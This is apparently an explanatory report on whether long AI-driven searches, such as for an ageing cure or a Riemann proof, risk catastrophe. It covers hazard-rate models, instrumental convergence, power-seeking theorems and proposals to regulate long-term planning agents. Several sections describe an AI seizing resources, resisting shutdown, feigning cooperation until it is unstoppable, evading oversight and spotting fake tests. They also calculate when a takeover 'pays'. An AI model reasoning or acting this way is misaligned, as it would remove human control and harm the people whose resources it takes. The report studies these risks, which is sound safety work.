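# Could a long search for knowledge destroy humanity before it succeeds?

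## What is the timing problem?

The timing problem arises when a search for knowledge takes so long, or needs so much power, that a catastrophe may happen before it succeeds. Possible examples are proving a hard theorem, curing ageing, building superintelligence (an AI system far better than the best humans at almost all intellectual work) and settling what humanity ought to value. Any of these could be very valuable, but only if somebody is there to receive the result, and a search that runs for decades exposes humanity to its dangers for decades.

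Suppose a laboratory builds a capable AI system and gives it the single task of finding a treatment that stops human ageing. This will probably take several decades. In the meantime, the system reads the literature, proposes experiments, orders materials, directs robots at the bench and requests more computing time. The *searcher* is whoever or whatever carries out a search. Here it is the AI system, but it could also be a laboratory with no AI or a whole civilisation.

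*Danger on arrival* is the chance that the result of the search causes catastrophe. Suppose that in year 30 the system delivers a treatment, a modified virus that carries new genes into the body's cells. Almost everyone alive takes it, and ten years later it kills them. *Danger along the way* is the chance that catastrophe happens while the search is still running, for example in year 12, before there is any treatment. Longer trials of the finished treatment would reduce the first danger but not the second, and they might even increase the second by prolonging the search.

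How much of the danger comes from the search and how much from its result depends heavily on the goal. A written proof is almost harmless, so nearly all the danger in looking for one comes from the search. With superintelligence, much of the danger comes from the result, which is itself a powerful system that acts in the world.

### Where danger along the way comes from

The first source of danger is the system doing the search. More computers, money and laboratory space make the system in the example more likely to find its treatment, so a system that pursues the treatment single-mindedly has a reason to acquire them, including from people who need them for something else. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, raised this worry about a machine set to prove a theorem. Preventing this is called the *control problem*, the technical task of building a very capable AI system that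 does what its makers intend and that people can correct or stop.

Even if the control problem were solved and the system did what its operators asked, the people who build and run it would still be a danger. They might let a pathogen escape during an experiment that the system was right to propose. They might skip safety checks because a competitor is close behind, or use a system built for medicine to develop weapons.

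Other hazards would threaten humanity even if the ageing project had never begun, such as a nuclear war over an unrelated quarrel, an engineered pandemic from a different laboratory, or an asteroid. They matter to the timing problem only because humanity has to survive the years of the search to see its result.

Some cases don't fit neatly into these categories. A rival state might bomb the laboratory because it fears what the owners will do with the treatment, starting a war that spreads, even though neither the searcher nor its creators attacked first. A workable test is whether the danger would remain if the search stopped. This war would not have happened without the project, so it counts as one of the project's risks.

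### What counts as catastrophe

The catastrophes at issue allow no second attempt. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined them as threats that could cause human extinction or destroy the potential of intelligent life that began on Earth. Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", as quoted in Convergence Analysis' *are existential risks just about humanity*. Both definitions cover more than extinction, so a permanent global tyranny could qualify even with billions of people still alive.

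Definitions of existential catastrophe differ in how much they include beyond extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves compares definitions based on lost value with those based on lost potential, and tentatively suggests that the best versions of each may be equivalent. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses a narrower definition, which covers only extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. For the timing problem, existential catastrophe can be defined as human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. This excludes a disaster from which civilisation recovers in two centuries, which would be terrible but would only delay the search for a cure.

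### How small yearly risks add up

The basic quantity is the *hazard rate*, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A constant hazard of 1% a year removes 1% of the remaining chance of survival each year, so the chance of surviving *t* years is 0.99<sup>*t*</sup>, or about 37% after a century rather than zero.

| Hazard rate | Survival after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
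|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.5% a year | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| 1% a year | 90% | 61% | 37% |

A 1% yearly risk, which looks tolerable to most people for a single year, adds up to more than a 50% chance of extinction over a long research programme. When the risk changes over time, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add up the hazard rate over the whole period to get the cumulative risk *X*, and the probability of survival is e^(−X). If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, *X* grows without limit and the probability of surviving forever is zero, however small the yearly risk.

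Nobody knows the real rate. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of ...* (2020) reports one well-known guess, Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 0.18% a year, which falls between the first two rows of the table. Ord's figure is a considered judgement, not a measurement. Very little of the risk is natural, if an estimate that Trammell and Aschenbrenner take from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues is right. That estimate, based on the record of large natural catastrophes and the typical survival of mammal species, puts the natural extinction hazard below 1 in 870,000 a year, or less than 1 in 8,000 over a century. So we can more or less leave the asteroid out of the calculation for the imagined search, and the hazards unrelated to the search that matter are the ones other people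 create.

### State risk and transition risk

*State risk* is danger that accumulates for as long as the world stays in a certain condition. *Transition risk*, or step risk, is danger that comes from a change of condition, such as switching on a new technology. According to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, the distinction seems to originate with Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*. The EA Forum piece illustrates state risk with an asteroid. Unless somebody deflects it, a collision by 2030 is more probable than a collision by 2029, because there is an extra year in which it can happen. Transition risk does not in general grow with the length of the transition, so there is no general presumption in favor of hurrying or delaying it.

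*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. The illness is the state risk and the operation is the transition risk, and a patient who considers only the dangers of the operation will decide badly. Which risk is larger is an empirical question. *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book, records that he thought the state risks of waiting in a world without advanced AI were low relative to the transition risk from AI. The book and the 2026 paper address slightly different questions, since the paper considers only people alive now, all of whom will eventually die of something.

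For the ageing project as a whole, danger along the way is roughly state risk and danger on arrival is roughly transition risk. But a long search also contains many small transitions, because each new experiment puts the world into a condition it has not been in before. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a presentation of their model, list a frontier virology laboratory as a case of transition risk, because the danger comes from developing something new. A search made up of ten thousand such developments therefore carries transition risk throughout.

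State risk also means that some danger remains even if the search is called off. Cancelling the ageing project, for example, would leave existing nuclear weapons in place. Much of the economic literature on risky technology assumes that standing still carries no danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner object, in a December 2025 version of their paper, that this assumption fails once any risky technology exists.

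### The race between result and catastrophe

A simple model shows how these quantities combine to determine whether the result or catastrophe is likely to come first. The model is this report's own illustration, and its rates are invented. Suppose the result arrives at a constant rate *q* per year and catastrophe at a constant rate *h* per year. Assume also that the two are independent, so that progress toward one doesn't change the likelihood of the other.

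The chance that neither has happened by time *t* is e^(−(q+h)t). In the next instant, of length d*t*, the result arrives with probability *q* d*t*. Multiplying the two gives the chance that the result arrives at exactly that moment with no catastrophe before it, and adding this up over all future moments gives

P(result first) = *q* / (*q* + *h*).

You can see this without calculus. If the race ends at a given moment, the odds that the result ended it, rather than the catastrophe, are *q* to *h*. Those odds are the same at every moment, so they are also the odds for the race as a whole.

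With *q* = 5% and *h* = 0.5% a year, the result comes before catastrophe with probability 5/5.5, or about 91%. Without catastrophe, the result would take 20 years on average. The probability depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so cutting both the yearly chance of success and the yearly hazard to a tenth would leave it unchanged.

The remaining 9% can be divided among its sources in proportion to their hazards. If the 0.5% hazard consists of 0.2% from the searcher, 0.1% from its creators and 0.2% from unrelated hazards, then the searcher destroys humanity first with probability 0.2/5.5, or about 3.6%, the creators with probability 1.8%, and something unrelated with probability 3.6%. The search itself therefore accounts for only a little over 5%, the combined share of the searcher and its creators, because the unrelated risk would exist anyway.

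The danger from the discovery itself is a separate factor. If the treatment, once found, has a 10% chance of causing catastrophe, the chance of reaching it and surviving it is 0.91 × 0.90, or about 82%. In this example, the risk from the treatment is about as large as the risk during the entire search. Unrelated hazards also remain after the search succeeds. A treatment for ageing, for instance, doesn't reduce the risk of nuclear war. A result that also reduced unrelated hazards would be worth more than the formula indicates.

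### How far to trust the constant rates

There is some evidence that *q* is constant. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal used a list of conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, compiled in 2014 and updated in 2020, with the dates each was posed and resolved. She estimated the fraction still open after any given number of years, using a method that also includes the unsolved conjectures. The data closely fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, which is the kind of curve a constant rate produces. This implies that a famous conjecture that has been open for eighty years is no more likely to be resolved next year than one that has been open for ten.

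A half-life of 117 years corresponds to a *q* of about 0.6% a year, far below the 5% in the example. With a hazard of 0.5%, the result has only about a 55% chance of coming first. Bergal warns that the data are probably skewed. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make the waits look too short. The hardest problems may also become the most famous, which would have the opposite effect.

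Recent events are evidence against a constant *q*. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes this as one of a series of such results. In the same month a Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems on its own, for a few hundred dollars each. A rate fitted to centuries of human effort was probably a poor guide to progress on these problems in 2026. It is unclear how far this applies to other searches. Most Erdős problems belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which according to Quanta Magazine have proved more accessible to language models than other areas of mathematics. A treatment for ageing, by contrast, needs experiments on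 living tissue, which can't be hurried.

The model can include a jump of this sort. If the hazard stays at 0.5% while *q* is 0.6% for fifty years and then rises to 5%, the chance that the result comes first is about 76%. That compares with 55% if there is no jump and 91% if *q* is 5% from the start. Most of the gap between 76% and 91% comes from the first fifty years, when the hazard was present but the search made little progress.

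Assuming a constant *q* slightly overstates a long search's chance of success, because it always leaves some chance of finding the answer early. If the search takes exactly 100 years and the annual hazard is 0.5%, humanity has a 61% chance of surviving until the answer is found. A constant-rate search with the same average length has a 67% chance of succeeding before humanity is destroyed. For an average of 20 years, the gap is less than one percentage point.

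The assumption that *q* and *h* are independent is harder to defend. Whatever makes the ageing system better at biology may also make it better at evading its operators, so *q* and *h* could rise together. A war could slow the research and raise the hazard at once. The model also counts only years, but a search takes effort as well, and the amount of effort per year can change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to substitute for human researchers would drive a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. Humanity would then face ten years of nuclear war risk, but possibly a hundred years' worth of risky experiments. The single variable *h* does not show whether the hazard depends on the time that passes, the effort that the searcher spends, or both, but whether it makes sense to hurry a dangerous search, slow it down or limit its resources depends on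 which it is.

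## Why would a machine set to prove a theorem endanger anyone?

Any danger in searching for a proof has to come from what the searcher does to find it, since the search doesn't require viruses or reactors. In the standard example, a machine given the task of settling the Riemann hypothesis works out that it would succeed sooner with more computers, so it takes over the Earth's resources to build them. People die because the machine is using the land, energy and materials they need to live, even though it isn't hostile to them and may find the proof.

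In 1859, Bernhard Riemann published the Riemann hypothesis, which claims that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from a well-understood set, have a real part of ½. According to Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*, a proof would greatly constrain where the prime numbers can lie, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for one since 2000.

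### Where the example comes from

People usually credit Marvin Minsky with the example, but the attribution is second-hand. Bostrom credits him in an endnote to *Superintelligence*, citing the 2010 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*.

Some separate evidence suggests that Minsky thought along these lines. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, recalls a conversation from about 1990, when Minsky chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky said that a machine trying to play perfect chess might, as a step towards that goal, turn everything in the universe into computers. Drexler wrote this down about 25 years later, and his version involves chess rather than the Riemann hypothesis. So Minsky very probably made the general point, but it's less certain that he used the Riemann hypothesis as his example.

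Yudkowsky (2001) uses the name "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early attempt to work out how to design a safe AI. In his version, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computronium (matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible) and exterminates humanity in the process. He saw two ways this could happen.

In the first, the AI has the broader goal of fulfilling people's requests, and the proof is only a step towards that. It doesn't look far enough ahead to notice that its plan would kill the people who asked for the proof. Yudkowsky thought this was avoidable. Even a crude check on how many grams of matter an action affects would show that the plan needed a closer look, and an AI clever enough to convert the solar system could see the problem. He also expected that, if AI systems were prone to such mistakes, researchers would see many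 harmless ones in the laboratory first.

In the second, the builders make the proof the AI's top-level goal, perhaps its only one. They want the proof for some further reason, and not badly enough to kill everyone for it, but the AI's goal includes neither that reason nor that limit. Yudkowsky thought that only extraordinarily reckless people would build such a system.

Bostrom was less reassured. He used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of *infrastructure profusion*, in which an agent turns large parts of the reachable universe into infrastructure for some goal and so prevents humanity from realising its potential. He paired it with a machine that makes paperclips. The paperclips themselves could do some of the harm by filling up the world, but a proof takes up almost no room, so all the harm comes from the hardware used to find it. Bostrom also argued that it is technically easier to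 build a machine that cares only about calculating digits of pi than one that cares about human welfare. If so, a team might build a single-minded machine because it didn't know how to make any other kind, which requires less recklessness than Yudkowsky supposed.

### The argument step by step

The argument behind the story has four premises:

1. The machine has the objective of settling the Riemann hypothesis, and nothing in the objective limits the means it may use.
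2. More resources would make the search faster or more likely to succeed.
3. The machine is able to take those resources, even if people resist.
4. The objective gives no weight to human interests.

If the machine also chooses whichever plan best serves its objective, it will take resources that people need whenever doing so helps the search more than it hinders it. Acquiring computers is then an instrumental goal, one the machine pursues only because it helps to reach another goal. The same reasoning applies to anything that protects the search, such as preventing people from switching the machine off. Researchers have also proved theorems about when agents seek power, which critics dispute, but the informal argument doesn't rely on them.

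None of the premises involves malice or ambition, although a common complaint about such stories is that they give machines a human lust for power. *Superintelligence 12*, another set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who asks why superhumanly intelligent robots would want to depose their masters or take over the world. He points out that being smart is different from wanting something. Bostrom agrees, and his argument depends on it. If intelligence doesn't bring particular goals with it, it doesn't bring concern for people either. The machine's only goal in the story is a proof, and it takes over the world to use the world's materials for that goal.

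Without the third premise, the machine would be a nuisance rather than a catastrophe. Today a mathematics program with the same objective could request more computing time, but its operators could refuse. Bostrom accepts that acquiring resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that has no easy way to get them or has rivals of similar power. His strongest conclusions concern a superintelligence that faces no serious opposition.

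I would expect most of the disagreement to come down to the fourth premise, and it carries the most weight in the argument.

 

A machine with a vague objective, a use for more computers and the power to seize them could still leave people unharmed if it cared enough about them. If it didn't, safety would depend on the machine staying too weak to act or on someone having anticipated every harmful method it might use.

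### When gathering resources is worth the time

Even if all four premises hold, gathering resources uses time that the machine could spend on the proof. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when it pays. Suppose the search would take *T* years with the computers the machine already has. Alternatively, the machine can spend *A* years gathering resources, making no progress on the proof, and then search *m* times as fast. The second plan takes *A* + *T*/*m* years, so it finishes sooner only if *A* + *T*/*m* < *T*. Rearranging gives

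*T* > *A*·*m* / (*m* − 1).

If gathering takes five years and makes the search 100 times faster, the threshold is 500/99, or about 5.05 years.

| Search with present computers | Gathering resources first | Effect of gathering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.01 years | 4 years slower |
| 10 years | 5.1 years | 4.9 years faster |
| 170 years | 6.7 years | 163 years faster |
| 1,000 years | 15 years | 985 years faster |

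A machine should gather resources first if its problem is hard, but start work immediately if the problem would take only a year. The third row is roughly the average wait implied by Bergal's half-life of 117 years for famous conjectures. *Superintelligence 12* makes a similar point without the arithmetic: long-term investment in infrastructure should be less valuable when time horizons are short and goals take few resources to fulfil.

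Once the speed-up is large, its exact size hardly affects the threshold. Making the search a million times faster instead of 100 times only lowers the threshold from 5.05 years to just over five. The threshold depends mainly on how long the gathering takes. If a more capable machine could do it in a month, gathering first would save time on any search that would otherwise take longer than about a month, including some problems that were once too easy to justify it.

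Human deaths don't appear in the formula because of the fourth premise. Suppose instead that the machine cares somewhat about people and would accept a delay of up to *H* years to avoid harming them. Gathering is then worthwhile only if *T* > (*A* + *H*)·*m* / (*m* − 1). With *H* = 1,000, the threshold rises to about 1,015 years. This would protect people from a machine that expects to search for 170 years, but not from one that expects to search for 2,000. If a machine counts every year of delay equally, a long enough search outweighs any fixed, finite concern for people. The fourth premise is therefore stronger than the argument needs, because too little weight on human interests can be as dangerous as none.

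### Why finding the proof might not end the danger

One would naturally expect the machine to stop once it had its proof. Yudkowsky held that a system has no reason to continue existing after it achieves a once-off goal, meaning one that no later event can undo. He thought it might then become inactive, keep pursuing some leftover subgoal or act at random.

Bostrom argues that a sensible machine would never be completely certain that it had succeeded. His example is a machine that has to produce a million paperclips. After making them, it could count them again, inspect each one, or build more computers to look for mistakes in its own reasoning. It might even have hallucinated the whole thing. The same applies to a proof. Software can check every step of a formal proof, but the software might contain a bug, and the hardware might have failed during the check.

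Suppose the machine initially puts the chance of an error at 1 in 1,000, and each independent check would catch half of any errors. After ten clean checks, the chance is about one in a million. Another check would add very little, but the machine would still run it if its objective gave no weight to anything else. It would keep taking resources for the search after the mathematicians considered it a success. The race model assumed that the searcher's hazard ended when the result arrived, so it would understate the danger from such a machine.

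This part of the argument is fragile, though, because even a small penalty for continuing in the machine's objective would make it stop once the remaining doubt was small enough. This doesn't show that designers can build in such a stopping rule reliably.

### Wouldn't a clever machine know what we meant?

A machine able to take over the Earth would understand that people who ask for a proof don't want to die for it. According to Bostrom, whose argument *Superintelligence 12* summarises, the machine would know what its programmers meant but wouldn't have the goal of doing it. This knowledge might even make matters worse, because the machine could use it to look cooperative until nobody could stop it. That would weaken Yudkowsky's hope of seeing warning signs in the laboratory, although he was thinking of honest mistakes rather than concealed plans.

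I think the reply is correct as far as it goes, but it only shows that understanding is not enough by itself.

If a machine can work out what people mean, its designers might be able to give it the goal of doing what people mean. A commenter on the same page gives the example of telling a machine to make ten paperclips without killing anyone or disturbing the world, and asks why we should assume it can understand the first half of that instruction if it can't understand the second.

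A machine set to prove a theorem could endanger people if its objective left out their interests, and in mathematics such an objective is easy to specify precisely. A short program can test whether a formal proof is valid without any information about people, but nobody has a program that tests whether the world is carrying on as usual. Designers don't have to give the machine that objective alone, however. Whether a system trained on proofs would come to pursue nothing else is an empirical question that the thought experiment can't settle.

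### What if more computers wouldn't help?

The second premise may be false for the Riemann hypothesis itself. Checking more zeros by computer could disprove the hypothesis by finding one in the wrong place, but it could never prove it, because there are infinitely many zeros. Most of the mathematicians interviewed by Scientific American think a proof needs new ideas. James Maynard of Oxford says he has no good idea how to start. He and Larry Guth of MIT made the biggest advance in decades by developing new techniques, but it only slightly tightened a known bound.

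If extra computing makes no difference, *m* is 1, gathering computers never saves time, and this part of the argument fails. If it makes the search 1% faster, the threshold with *A* = 5 is 505 years, so the machine has much less reason to take over anything. In either case, the machine might still have reason to protect itself from being switched off, but it wouldn't need a planet's worth of computers.

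A machine may get its ideas by computing, which weakens this objection. The Google DeepMind agent's Erdős results suggest that computing time can produce new mathematics for at least some problems. Nobody knows whether that extends to the Riemann hypothesis. Without that answer, the machine would act on its own estimate of *m*.

Another version of the objection is that the computing a search needs grows very quickly. A contributor to Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015) points out that proving theorems belongs to a class of problems that, as far as anyone knows, take exponentially more computing as they get larger, unless somebody finds a simplifying structure to exploit. If each extra step in a proof doubles the work, a hundred times as much computing only allows proofs six or seven steps longer.

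This is a good reason to doubt that the machine would succeed, but the machine could still be dangerous. For any particular proof, searching a hundred times faster would cut a trillion-year search to ten billion years, so the machine would gain by gathering more and more computers. Unless the machine gives up, humanity could lose the Earth to a search that has almost no chance of finishing.

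## Does a longer horizon make the searcher more dangerous?

A longer horizon can make a searcher more dangerous, because seizing power usually takes time and pays off later. Minsky's machine would spend five years gathering computers only if it valued a proof that arrived after that. But a patient searcher would still need a harmful goal and the ability to take over, and researchers disagree about how likely real AI systems are to combine all three.

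"Horizon" can mean how long a system runs, how far ahead it plans, or how far into the future its goals extend. A thermostat may run for twenty years without planning anything, while a chess program may look thirty moves ahead in a game that ends within the hour. How far a system's goals extend depends on its training. If trainers score a system at the end of each week, nothing that happens afterwards affects that score, so training does not directly reward it for pursuing results in the following month.

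A system's horizon can mean how long it runs, how far ahead it plans, or how far into the future it cares about outcomes, and these can differ. An AI that works on ageing for thirty years as a series of separate one-day jobs may not care about anything beyond the current day's job. A system that runs for ten minutes could write a plan that takes decades to carry out. A slow takeover needs a system that plans far ahead and cares about the distant future, while a long running time mainly provides the opportunity.

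### How patience changes the choice

The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much an agent values a reward one step away compared with the same reward now. A reward *t* steps away counts for γ<sup>*t*</sup> of its full value. If each step is a month and γ is 0.9, a reward a year away counts for 28% of an immediate one. If γ is 0.99, it counts for 89%.

Suppose a research system can earn 1 point a month, starting now, with the one method its equipment allows. Or it can spend twelve months acquiring equipment, earning nothing, and then choose among several methods, the best of which earns 3 points a month. If γ is the monthly discount factor, the first plan is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total and the second is worth 3γ<sup>12</sup>/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the totals are 10 and about 8.5, so the system uses the method it already has. With γ = 0.99, they are 100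 and about 266, so it acquires equipment first. The second plan becomes better when γ rises above about 0.913.

Impatience offers less protection than this example suggests. In the last section, the machine could finish its proof in 170 years with its present computers, or in 6.7 years if it gathered more first. If the proof is its only reward, the two plans are worth γ<sup>170</sup> and γ<sup>6.7</sup>, so gathering is worth more for every γ between 0 and 1. Impatience helps only if the machine can also earn a reward sooner, such as a small one for doing what its operators ask. At a yearly γ of 0.5, a proof in 6.7 years is worth less than 1% of an immediate one, so even a modest reward for obedience would outweigh it.

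A fixed deadline works differently. Suppose the machine's only goal is to have a proof by a certain date. With a five-year deadline, neither plan finishes in time, so the machine has no reason to take over anything. With a seven-year deadline, only the plan that gathers computers first can succeed. With a 200-year deadline, both plans succeed, and the machine needs extra computers only as insurance. The danger therefore jumps when the horizon becomes long enough for a takeover to be worthwhile, and under a deadline it can fall again once the machine has enough time to succeed without one.

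### What the power-seeking theorem proves

These examples give the machine a particular goal, but in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what an agent would do under most possible goals. They used a finite Markov decision process, a simplified world with a limited number of states. Each state has a fixed reward, and the agent's action in a state determines its chance of moving to each state next. The agent knows which state it is in and always acts to maximize its discounted reward.

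Turner and colleagues define the power that a state *s* gives an agent as

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\* is the largest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward the agent gets whatever it does next. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

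Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. In a dead end the agent gets a single draw, so its power is 1/2. If it can settle in either of two states, it gets the larger of two draws, which averages 2/3. Turner and colleagues also consider a state where the agent can either stay put or visit a neighbouring state and come straight back. An agent that counts only the next step has a power of 2/3 there, but a fully patient one has only 7/12 because it can't keep the neighbour's reward. An agent's power in the same position can therefore depend on γ.

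A particular goal could favour anything, including being switched off, so the theorem is about what "most" goals favour. To define "most", Turner and colleagues take a reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way. A claim holds for most reward functions if, whichever function they start from, at least as many shuffled versions support it as oppose it.

The paper proves one result for every discount factor. Suppose one action leads to a set of options that contains a relabelled copy of everything a second action leads to, and each set can be reached only through its own action. Then, for most reward functions, the first action gives the agent at least as much power as the second and is at least as likely to be optimal. Few environments have this symmetry.

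Another result covers many more environments, but only at γ = 1, where the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time. Temporary rewards don't affect that average, so all that matters is where the agent can end up. Shutdown is usually one of many places to end up, so avoiding it is optimal under most reward functions. For example, in a version of Pac-Man without the usual score, staying alive is optimal under most reward functions.

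Less is known about what happens just below γ = 1. Power changes continuously with γ, so an action that gains strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so at values close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave to future work how the actions that are *optimal* at 1 relate to those that are optimal nearby.

An invented example shows how patience can affect the optimal choice. An agent can switch itself off, which puts it in one permanent state, or walk down a corridor and settle in whichever of nine rooms it likes best. Each state again has a random reward between 0 and 1. If the corridor is *n* steps long, the value of walking gives the best room a weight of γ<sup>*n*</sup> and the corridor the remaining weight. The best of nine draws averages 0.9 and the corridor averages 0.5, so the chance that walking is optimal is 0.5 + 0.4γ<sup>*n*</sup>.

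| Discount factor | Rooms 1 step away | Rooms 52 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 74% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 88% |

If each step is a week, options a year away hardly influence an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, but they strongly influence one with γ = 0.999. An impatient agent still avoids shutdown when the options it would lose are close in time.

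The theorem is far from showing that a searcher with a long horizon would destroy humanity. It covers optimal agents, and trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they haven't proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Seeking power isn't always optimal even in their model. In one of their counterexamples, the action that leads to more power (3/4 rather than 2/3) is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

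### When power-seeking is predictable

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) drops the assumption that an agent adds up discounted rewards. His agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events and cares only about the final outcome. The agent has more power when it can produce a wider range of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that a second position offers and others too, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position widens the range in every direction, as extra money or computing might, the agent will almost certainly choose it.

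Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, which makes them much harder to rank. Suppose an agent has two options and there are ten possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest prefers A, because it can avoid that outcome for certain instead of with probability 11/12. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers B, which gives it a chance of 1/4 instead of 1/9. Tarsney uses a case like this to prove that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will do.

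An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would have reason to take that power, unless it expects to do very well without it or would lose a lot by trying. In a world of many strong rivals, where nobody can get close to absolute power, we may be able to predict relatively little from this argument.

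A longer horizon might matter because it gives an agent time to gain more power. An agent that can plan and act over decades might get close to absolute power, while one with a week probably couldn't, unless it were extraordinarily capable. Tarsney doesn't prove this, and how much power an agent can gain depends on its abilities and rivals as much as on time.

A machine set to prove a theorem is easier to predict than his random agent, since we know its goal. It resembles the agent that aims for only one outcome, so it should favour whatever makes a proof more likely.

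### The case for banning long-term planning agents

Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They are especially worried about agents that are trained with rewards, a method called reinforcement learning, and that plan over long periods far more effectively than people can.

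When such an agent aims to maximise its reward and its operators at some point withhold that reward, it has a strong reason to remove human oversight if it gets the chance. Cohen and colleagues argue that long-term planning agents in general have a similar incentive to deceive people and escape their control.

They also argue that tests are unlikely to reveal this. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by the Berkeley research centre where Cohen worked, says it is hard to find out whether a system would escape without giving it an opportunity to do so. A capable agent may notice that an opportunity is fake and behave well, while a real opportunity could lead to the disaster the test was meant to prevent. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose strict controls on the resources needed to build such agents, as well as mandatory reporting.

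The strength of the incentive to take over depends on how much reward the agent gets by obeying. Suppose an obedient agent receives its reward on 90% of days. If it attempted a takeover, it would go 30 days without reward, then receive a reward every day if it succeeded or never again if it failed. The takeover is worthwhile only if its chance of success multiplied by γ<sup>30</sup> is more than 0.9. With a daily discount factor γ of 0.99, even a certain takeover isn't worth the delay. With γ = 0.9999, the agent needs slightly more than a 90% chance of success, and greater patience can't lower that threshold below 90%. But if obedience brought a reward on only 10% of days, a very patient agent would attempt a takeover with only slightly more than a 10% chance of success. A searcher whose operators keep it on a few slow computers could get that little from obeying.

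I think the testing problem is the strongest part of the case. Tests are still useful, because a system that tries to escape during one has revealed something important. But a clean result is weak evidence if the agent could recognise the test, and it gets weaker as agents become more capable.

An incentive to remove human control isn't enough to justify a ban, because it may not outweigh everything else an agent cares about. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because nobody can directly observe how far ahead a system's goals extend. Instead, *Position* (2025) proposes regulating AI agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously, which are easier to observe. But an agent could take a long series of actions without having any long-term aim.

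### From seeking resources to disempowering humanity

An agent can want more resources without wanting so many that it would disempower humanity to get them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. So an agent may not pursue power even if power would help it achieve some goal, and if it does pursue power, it may stop well short of world domination.

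The argument for catastrophe needs what Thorstad calls *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain values so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. An ordinary mismatch between an AI system's goals and ours doesn't establish this. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. To be dangerous in this way, a system would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so much that the feasible gains outweighed disempowerment.

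A longer horizon can make the second kind of mismatch more likely. Suppose an agent would gain 1 point a year from controlling the world's computers, and counts disempowering humanity as a single loss of 100 points. With a yearly γ of 0.9, the gains add up to 10 points, so it leaves people alone. With γ = 0.999, they add up to 1,000, so it takes over. But if it counts the loss as 2 points for every year people remain disempowered, the loss is twice the gain at any γ. A long horizon is dangerous in this example only because the agent counts its own gains every year but the harm to people once.

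Thorstad considers whether training could produce a severe mismatch by accident. Researchers have trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it collected keys and ignored the chests. He replies that this was a very simple system and language models understand instructions and morality much better. When he told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research.

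His example is some evidence against the idea that an AI would take every instruction literally, but it is weak evidence about how a searcher would act while working. A model that gives the right answer in a conversation may act differently after long training on a task that rewards only results, and Cohen and colleagues would add that a capable agent has reason to give reassuring answers. Still, these possibilities don't show that training will produce the severe mismatch, so Thorstad is still right to ask for a further premise.

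He also raises three objections to Turner and colleagues' theorem. The first is that it mainly concerns shutdown. An agent that is already trying to disempower humanity would probably resist being switched off, but this doesn't explain why it would have such a goal. Resistance to shutdown does make any other fault harder to correct, as the theorem's defenders can reply, and that is important for safety, but it still doesn't explain why an agent would try to disempower humanity.

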